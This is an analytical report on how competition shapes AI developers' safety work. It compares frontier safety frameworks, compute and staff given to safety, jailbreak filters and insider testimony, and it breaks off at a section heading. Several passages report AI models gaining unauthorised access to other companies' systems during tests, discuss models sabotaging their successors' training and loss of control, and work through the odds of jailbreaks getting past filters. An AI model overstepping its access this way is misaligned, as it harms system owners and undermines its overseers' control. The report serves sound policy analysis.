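Investigators with access to company records can find out how pressure reaches the people who design a product, which accident statistics do not reveal. A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, and another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

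The US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic majority staff. It identifies five main factors, which JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists as production pressures, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Competition with Airbus's new A320neo created the production pressures and led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its schedule. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max* quotes Rick Larsen, the chair of the aviation subcommittee, as saying that senior managers had countdown clocks installed in conference rooms.

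"Conflicted representation" refers to people on Boeing's payroll who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes decided in Boeing's favour against its own inspectors' recommendations.

One case cannot establish how often rivalry leads to a dangerous design. Airbus was in the same race, so rivalry alone does not explain why Boeing's plane was the one that crashed, and the committee's staff also rejected any single cause. The case does show a weakness in the idea that companies will manage a risk if they bear enough of the harm. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's own losses in the billions of dollars. Boeing would have had strong reason to fix the software if it had expected such losses,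 but its engineers had made faulty assumptions about the plane, so the prospect of losses did little to prevent the crashes.

### People playing an AI race

Experimenters can set the level of danger in a race, which they cannot do when studying real airlines. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the choices of 338 participants who were recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised the player's risk of a setback. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

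The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, unless a setback wiped out all of that player's earnings. A player who had always chosen the unsafe option faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The first result is less surprising because, with the game's payoffs, the best choice depends on the other team at both levels of risk.

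Players responded to each other's choices. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates show no sign that a lead encouraged caution.

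The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Older contest experiments reviewed in the paper give some independent support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. People in them often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

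### How much of this applies to AI

The garages, factories and airlines dealt mostly with hazards that engineers understood. They also had countable failures and answered to a regulator. Developers can also count everyday harms such as fraud, so this evidence applies fairly directly to those harms. It is harder to apply to catastrophes that have never happened.

The finding about garages should hold without any of these conditions. It requires only that customers want something that harms other people and can tell which company will provide it. AI customers can tell easily, because they see a refusal at once and can quickly try another model. Leniency may matter less to AI developers, though, because they can compete on both price and capability, while New York's garages could not compete on price. If the rest of the pattern holds, new developers with few customers will be the most tempted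 to be lenient, and developers whose customers find it hard to switch will be the least tempted.

The bias of the Gujarat auditors should also carry over to AI, since it came from the factories' power to choose and pay them. It could be worse among the outside evaluators whom AI companies invite in if nobody repeats their measurements. Someone with enough authority could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, whatever hazard they were testing for. Repeating the measurements would be less useful for AI than for wastewater, where a second measurement helps show how dirty the water is. If two teams ran the same test of whether a model helps with weapons and got the same score, they would have confirmed the score, but the test might still miss the danger.

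The Gujarat cleanup depended on honest reports and also on the regulator's power to fine factories, close them or cut off their electricity. An accurate report on an AI model might change nothing if none of its readers had comparable power over the developer.

Rose's numbers do not transfer to AI developers such as Anthropic, because the airlines' margins were mostly within about ten points of breaking even, whereas Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 exceeded its revenue. Anthropic also has large cash reserves, so its poor margin does not mean that it lacks money for safety. Madsen's finding may be more relevant to a newly listed company with quarterly expectations to meet, but only if near-misses on financial targets actually cause airlines to be less careful.

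The most reassuring result, that flying did not become more dangerous after US airline deregulation in 1978, is the hardest to apply to AI. The government stopped controlling fares but kept its safety rules, and passengers, insurers and newspapers all noticed when a plane crashed. In AI, the rules are new and the worst failures have not yet happened, so the airlines' record is weak evidence of how developers will manage risks under competition.

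The race experiment involved no regulator, so a developer needs only to see a rival cutting corners to react as the players did. But the players knew the exact odds of a setback, while AI developers disagree about theirs. The experiment does not show whether that uncertainty would make developers more or less careful.

The 737 MAX is probably the closest match for the severe AI risks, because the danger came from new software whose behaviour its makers had misjudged, and they had few earlier failures to learn from. Aviation's regulator was experienced, but it had left much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. An AI regulator that depended on developers for its staff or its test results would have the same weakness and far less experience.

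## Which risks the companies' written policies cover

AI developers have tried to write safety rules for the worst risks before accidents happen. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, proposed that companies state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. Anthropic published the first such safety framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

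### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure that starts with a danger and ends with a decision about a model. For biological weapons, it works like this:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. In one, a novice with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
2. It sets capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives that novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without a human.
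3. Staff test the model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. They use a version that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study.
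5. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could still happen, choose safeguards against each, and measure how well they work.
6. The group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI had not worked out the safeguards for Critical models when it published the framework, so it wrote that it would halt development of any such model until it had worked them out.

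The tests can miss abilities that users later draw out, so OpenAI treats a result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It did so in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and that it would revise the framework. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

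Anthropic used to follow a similar if-then rule. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For each threshold, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Those recommendations call for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, because Anthropic found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid.

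Anthropic's promises about its own actions vary a great deal between risks. For biological and chemical weapons, it promises to maintain specific protections, including filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. For misaligned AI, meaning models that might pursue aims their developers did not intend, it mainly promises to describe the models' abilities, their behaviour and its own monitoring in its risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* interprets this commitment the same way. For automated AI research, the plans come from a published list of goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

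Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that severe misalignment running unnoticed through a whole model is "very unlikely". An outside expert can dispute a claim like that in detail, which is an advantage over a bare test score, but there is no set threshold for deciding that the argument has failed.

### The lists side by side

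The table compares five developers' frameworks. "Threshold" means the developer has set a capability threshold for the risk and attached safeguards to it. "Mentioned" means the framework names the risk without setting a threshold, and "absent" means the framework does not cover the risk. The entries for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy, and those for OpenAI come from the Preparedness Framework. The entries for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) follow METR's December 2025 comparison.

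| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Mentioned | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold, but safeguards are goals | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Absent |
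| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Threshold, but mainly reporting | Mentioned | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fraud, job loss, erosion of shared knowledge | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The entries for xAI are coarser than the others because its policy outlines thresholds for two broad groups of risks, malicious use and loss of control. OpenAI's "mentioned" entry for loss of control understates what its policy requires. The policy has no threshold for models that act on their own for long periods, but it requires a report on the safeguards against misalignment for a model that reaches High in any other category.

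Two developers can list the same risk but set very different thresholds for it. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several straight months in which new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Its High threshold is far lower. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, but the only safeguard this threshold requires is tighter security.

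Anthropic's missing entry for cyberattacks is the oddest gap in the table, because cybersecurity is the only one of the four dangers in Amodei's June proposal for outside testing that has no threshold in his own company's policy. Anthropic deals with the requirements of California's law in a separate compliance framework, so the gap does not mean that it ignores cyberattacks. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin calls that framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

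### What entered and left the lists

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle the risk by limiting political campaigning, investigating misuse, and using its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and conceded that current models do not yet fully live up to it.

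Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond to persuasion but does not think this excuses OpenAI. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. This is a good objection, because OpenAI's reasons apply to ordinary influence campaigns, which it can detect by watching for networks of fake accounts, but do not explain why a model that persuasive would fall short of severe harm. OpenAI may have thought such a model too unlikely to plan for, but it did not say so.

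In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks to those it researches. It said that making a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also split its old model autonomy category. It set thresholds for self-improvement and moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own to the research list, because the threat models were not mature enough.

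Google DeepMind did the opposite on persuasion and added harmful manipulation to its policy. METR's comparison lists the new category but gives no reason for it. European rules now name the same risk, which may partly explain the addition.

Anthropic has changed its list of risks several times. In October 2024 it added a threshold for automated AI research and stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, saying that the capability levels it had first considered did not require them. METR listed the 2025 policy as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated research, and cyber operations. The current thresholds omit radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Anthropic refers readers to a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026), for its reasoning behind the rewritten policy.

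The rewrite also added a separate threshold for high-stakes sabotage, which Anthropic now calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers models with enough access and skill that they could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a case about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that by February 2026 it was finding it harder and harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed that threshold. It had also already promised reports on sabotage for its strongest models.

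### What the law asks them to cover

Lawmakers have not required the companies to adopt a much longer list of risks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's sample framework, drawn mainly from the Code, has four primary categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation (METR, 2025). The framework's definition of a systemic risk is much wider and includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to "society at large". Developers are supposed to look for further risks that fit the definition, but they have to find and name those risks themselves.

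In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules. It covers the same four categories and includes California's much lower threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It also covers a model that escapes the control of its developer or user, or that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

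Lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths to 50 adds few new kinds of risk, because California's definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds or a million lost jobs do not count as a single incident.

The law brought persuasion back into an OpenAI framework a year after the company had removed it, but without thresholds. Under the Code, developers should set measurable levels for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI has three for cyberattacks, while its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before release. That may be true of influence campaigns, which become visible only when someone runs one. It also means that, unlike for cyberattacks, OpenAI has no defined level of manipulation ability at which it would hold a model back.

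### How much the frameworks commit a company to

A company can list a risk in its policy and still manage it poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

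Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the novelty of the field does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best practices would have scored 75. Most companies, for example, described no senior executive in charge of risk.

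Three of the weaknesses affect which risks get managed. Most frameworks scored near zero on finding risks that nobody has yet identified, so a list of risks drawn up in advance will probably stay unchanged. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk is acceptable. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. This last finding also fits Anthropic's newer policy, which promises to report on misalignment.

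Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its policy says. The scoring also required judgment, and the benchmark came from earlier work by Campos and others that a member of the team had led. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34 percent applies to a version no longer in force.

### What usage policies cover

The usage policies that customers have to accept cover fraud, surveillance and bad medical advice. The version Anthropic introduced on 12 November 2026 forbids deceptive political and commercial campaigns, election interference, weapons development and unauthorised surveillance, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). In health, law and finance, a person with the authority to change Claude's recommendations must review them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*.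 Where Claude controls machinery, a qualified human must watch and be able to stop it.

Usage policies cover far more risks than safety frameworks do, but they apply to customers after a model is released, while frameworks apply to the developer before release. Both cover weapons and election interference, and a developer can use the same monitoring for both. But a usage policy alone doesn't require the developer to review whether it should have released a model, however much fraud customers commit with it.

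Usage policies also address only harms that involve someone breaking a rule, so they do little about job loss, because an employer who cuts staff breaks none. They forbid propaganda, which is partly responsible for the erosion of shared knowledge, but that erosion could also happen because millions of people ask a chatbot instead of reading a newspaper, without any of them doing anything wrong. The frameworks have no threshold for either risk.

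Concentration of power is a harder case because the developer itself might gain it. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this. It justifies its threshold for automated research partly by the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and it recommends that companies reaching that threshold have controls on what even their chief executive can do with their models. But this recommendation is in the industry-wide part of the policy, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally.

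### Whether a short list is deliberate focus

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they keep their lists of risks short on purpose. OpenAI set a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research.

There is a sound economic argument for limiting a framework to catastrophic risks, since it adds pressure where a company has the least financial incentive to act. Covering more risks might also mean less work on each one. Cohere's framework covers child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and it got the lowest score of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But this is weak evidence of a trade-off, because they designed their criteria for catastrophic risks.

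OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, severe, new because of AI, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably arrive gradually and governments could soften it, so it would fail the last test. Nuclear weapons are as severe as anything on the list, but OpenAI moved them off it partly because it could not measure the danger. Requiring measurement is reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can test for would be hard to apply. Still, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, the firmest commitments go to work that a company can measure.

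The differences between the companies are also hard to explain by the severity of the risks alone. A cyberattack does the same damage whichever company's model helped with it, yet four of the five have a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic does not. Three have a threshold for automated AI research, while Meta and xAI do not. Some of this may be honest disagreement about which dangers are close. The agreement on biological and chemical weapons suggests that the companies converge when the evidence is strong enough.

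A company that focuses on a few risks also needs to notice when it has chosen the wrong ones, and the frameworks scored near zero on this. And it needs someone else to manage the rest. Fraud is largely managed outside the frameworks, because the same companies employ people to look for it, but when a framework leaves out job loss, the company has no safeguard against it at all.

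## Where staff, computing power and research go

A company can name a risk in its policy and still give it few people and little computing power. Safety work needs computing power as well as staff because researchers run models many times to find out how they misbehave, and the filters that screen customers' requests run on the same kind of chips used to serve those customers. A budget broken down by risk would show directly how a developer prioritizes risks, but the companies have released only partial information, most of which describes a change rather than a total.

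### Figures from the companies

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its unnamed sources said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team that its requests for computing power had been declined, and that other executives took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

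Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later repeated the 20 percent figure but applied it to safety work in general, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. This broader promise is much easier to keep, because "safety" can include filters that a product would need anyway.

A newer figure has a similar problem. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI's Mark Chen, the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety. The figure doesn't show safety's total share, since a 5 percent move could have raised it from 1 percent to 6 or from 15 to 20. It also doesn't show how the computing power is split between risks such as cyberattacks and harm to teenagers.

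Some of that computing may be used for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the computing that work requires. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5 percent to the company's total. Monitoring could therefore account for most of Chen's figure or hardly any of it.

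Anthropic has instead disclosed staff numbers. It moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people would be about 2 percent of the 5,300 Anthropic employed in September, though their share of the technical staff must be higher. Anthropic has not said how many people worked on safety before the move, so outsiders cannot calculate the new total.

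The transfers are probably a sacrifice for Anthropic, because they take people away from building the next model. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) counted the staff moves among several sacrifices by the company. Another asked whether the training delay announced with them was "safety-washing", and whether the computing power would simply go to a later stage of training other models.

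The kind of work in the new jobs also matters. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, describes the 100 as joining Anthropic's "safety team", but Mathur's list of projects includes security, and much of Anthropic's security work protects model weights from theft. Stolen weights could help an attacker hurt a great many people, but they are also the company's most valuable property. An engineer who moves to weight security may therefore be working on a risk that the company already had a financial incentive to manage.

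Amodei's broadest claim is that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) counts informing the public and studying economic disruption as part of this work, and mentions advocacy for regulation alongside it. All of this may be useful, but research on unemployment, for example, does not make a model harder to misuse.

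Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of effort. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the change, according to WPXI. If AI does more of the work of building the next model, moving 100 people away slows that work less than it once would have. But safety staff can use AI too. Mathur reports that Claude is speeding up Anthropic's effort to replace outside software with more secure code of its own. To judge the balance, an outsider would need to know how much of the AI's working time goes to building models and how much goes to safety.

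The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If a company did spread such a team among its product groups, the same people might keep doing the same tests. But they would share managers and deadlines with people whose work is easier to measure, which is risky according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

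### Where restricted computing goes

A developer that restricts one model for safety reasons can use the freed chips for other work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved its model Astra into more secure computing environments because of preliminary evidence of its hacking ability. According to figures published by OpenAI, the computing allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

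Together, the figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction worked as intended for Astra but left little computing idle. The figures do not show how much of the reallocated computing went to safety research rather than ordinary development.

OpenAI takes this as a lesson about flexibility, because computing power stays valuable after a new control is introduced. A company therefore loses less by adopting a safeguard, which makes it more likely to adopt one. But a restriction on one model may also hardly slow the company as a whole. One week is a short time to judge by, and over a longer period OpenAI might have found that the other models used the extra chips inefficiently.

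### What the companies publish

Counting research papers, which anyone can do, is another way to see which risks get attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety or reliability and sorted these by subject.

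They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, mainly alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. They identified gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, invented facts, and copyright. The safety frameworks also omit several of these risks, so the published research does not seem to make up for the omissions.

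A count of papers can mislead, though, because one paper may take two people a month and another fifty people a year. Companies also have good reasons not to publish some of their work. A detailed account of how a developer catches fraudsters would help fraudsters, and a frank study of copied text could help the company's opponents in a copyright case. Publishing alignment research has fewer of these drawbacks and attracts recruits. The gap in published work is therefore probably wider than the gap in effort. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to data on how people use the companies' models, so that they could study the neglected harms even if the companies did not.

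### What Anthropic's policy did to priorities

Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the most detailed account of how a safety policy redirects effort inside a company. He published it alongside the new version and said the views were his own.

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He hoped they would work as a "forcing function": a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set in public, so its staff would hurry to meet it.

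He thinks this worked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The policy called for strong protection against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and researchers prioritized a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of that pressure. Other teams had to keep the filters cheap to run and fit them into the systems that serve customers. Staff also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked and decide who should be exempt. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

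Many of the people involved were busy with other things and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky expects that, without a declared goal, only some of them would have prioritized the work, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right. Under the policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer followed decisions across the company that might affect the goal. Anthropic also published a report on its protections, and when staff discussed changing one, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

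Anthropic's filters against biological attacks are an exception to the rule that a company pays for a safeguard only if it saves the company money. Anthropic built them even though it would bear very little of the harm from such an attack and the filters annoyed some paying customers. Founders who cared about the risk may have been willing to pay for the work from the start. Karnofsky's account suggests that their willingness was not enough, because the work also depended on dozens of decisions by people elsewhere in the company.

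He is less sure that it was the right use of the effort. Anthropic switched on the protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and put great effort into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its computers. Model weights are very large files, so these limits would make stealing them slow. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but staff disagreed about their goal. Some thought it was to stop even a skilled employee with permission to use the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets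 even without the limits.

He worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to spend too little on the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. Later events are consistent with this. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to two faults in the models' behaviour. Mathur reports that by the end of November the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

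Neither fact proves Karnofsky right. The three incidents began with a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment, and Amodei says the number of security issues is typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry. Anthropic might have had as many issues if it had never limited its data connections.

Karnofsky also describes what happened when the policy's goals were out of reach. The next level of protection would have required defending model weights against state-backed thieves, which he believed no company moving at Anthropic's speed could do. Staff could try long shots, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon, and the earlier urgency disappeared. He concluded that goals drive effort best when they are ambitious but achievable.

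Before adopting each goal in its new policy, which also dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they could do it and whether their time might reduce more risk elsewhere. This should waste less effort, but it also favours problems that engineers already know how to solve. Much of the work on misaligned AI is exploratory, so no one can promise a result by a certain date. A company that chose its goals mainly for being achievable could meet many of them while making little progress on the risk it feared most.

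Karnofsky helped invent the policy he is judging and led the work on the replacement he is defending, so he has reasons both to praise the idea and to criticize the old version. His account is still valuable because he names specific measures and says which he doubts. A company trying only to look good would be unlikely to admit that its main security project might have been a poor choice.

### A few topics or many

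Karnofsky asks but does not answer whether it is better to resist jailbreaks very well on a few topics or moderately well on many. The answer depends on how much harm a single successful jailbreak can do.

If a filter stops 90 percent of attempts to get forbidden help, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of getting through at least once. If the filter stops 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Someone building a biological weapon might need only one success, so a moderately good filter does little to stop a patient attacker. Scammers, however, need a steady supply of successes. If each success takes ten attempts on average, they work more slowly and some give up, so a moderately good filter prevents a good deal of fraud.

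This example supports very strong filters for the few topics where one success could be catastrophic and moderate filters for everything else. In practice, every filter is weaker than in the example, because a wording that works once will often work again and attackers share such wordings. But a company can also close an account that keeps asking. If it did so after five blocked requests, the 90 percent filter would stop 59 percent of attackers who had only one account each. The same monitoring works for many topics at once, which reduces the need to choose between covering few topics and covering many.

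Developers also have to choose how to divide money and staff among risks. Anthropic's weapons filters took work from many parts of the company, and the same people might instead have improved several other safeguards. Whether they should have depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which Anthropic's trial did not settle. An AI-assisted biological attack may never happen but could have thousands of victims or more, whereas fraud is certain to have victims.

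### What insiders report

When safety staff leave a company, they sometimes describe how it treated their work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, as Fortune reported at the time. In August, Fortune (2024) reported on an exodus of OpenAI researchers who worked on keeping very capable AI systems safe.

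David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in 2026 after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his later essay in The Atlantic. Robinson argues that failures are inevitable because OpenAI deals with problems only once they emerge. He wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, and says that OpenAI and other developers work with "far less redundancy and rigor". He thinks he should have stayed and fought for a change of approach, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

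If Robinson is right, companies direct resources to risks that have already caused an embarrassing incident and give little to dangers that have not yet appeared. The timing of the companies' moves partly supports him. In August 2026, OpenAI explained its new monitoring and security measures by citing the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had broken into another AI company's systems the month before. But it also cited the early evidence about Astra, which was a warning about a future danger. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted Anthropic's training delay in November.

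Testimony like this is strongest when it concerns something the speaker saw. Leike was in a position to know whether his team got the computing power it asked for, and Fortune's sources gave a matching account, although some of them may have been his colleagues. Such testimony is weaker evidence of why executives refused, since they may have doubted that the experiments would work, and it cannot show what share of the company's resources went to safety. Robinson's first-hand knowledge is of OpenAI, so his criticism of other developers deserves less weight.

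People who leave are also not typical of the staff. They may be more worried than their colleagues or may have lost an internal argument, and some go to competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic. Those who stay have reasons to keep quiet, including their jobs and shares, so their silence is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The number of departures means little unless we also know how many people were hired to do the same work.

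Leike and Robinson write mainly about very capable AI and the danger of losing control of it. They say little about whether OpenAI has enough people working on fraud, bad medical advice or copyright. But work that is hard to measure depends heavily on people like them, and when they leave, the company must either find others or give someone a stronger reason to do the work.

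## How safety commitments changed as rivals advanced

In the first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and release if its models were about to reach the next level of dangerous ability before the safeguards for that level were ready. In October 2024, Anthropic called the framework "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It kept that wording in May 2025 and removed it in February 2026. By then, other developers had written competitor clauses, which let them lower a safeguard if a rival's was weaker.

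### An exception that widened

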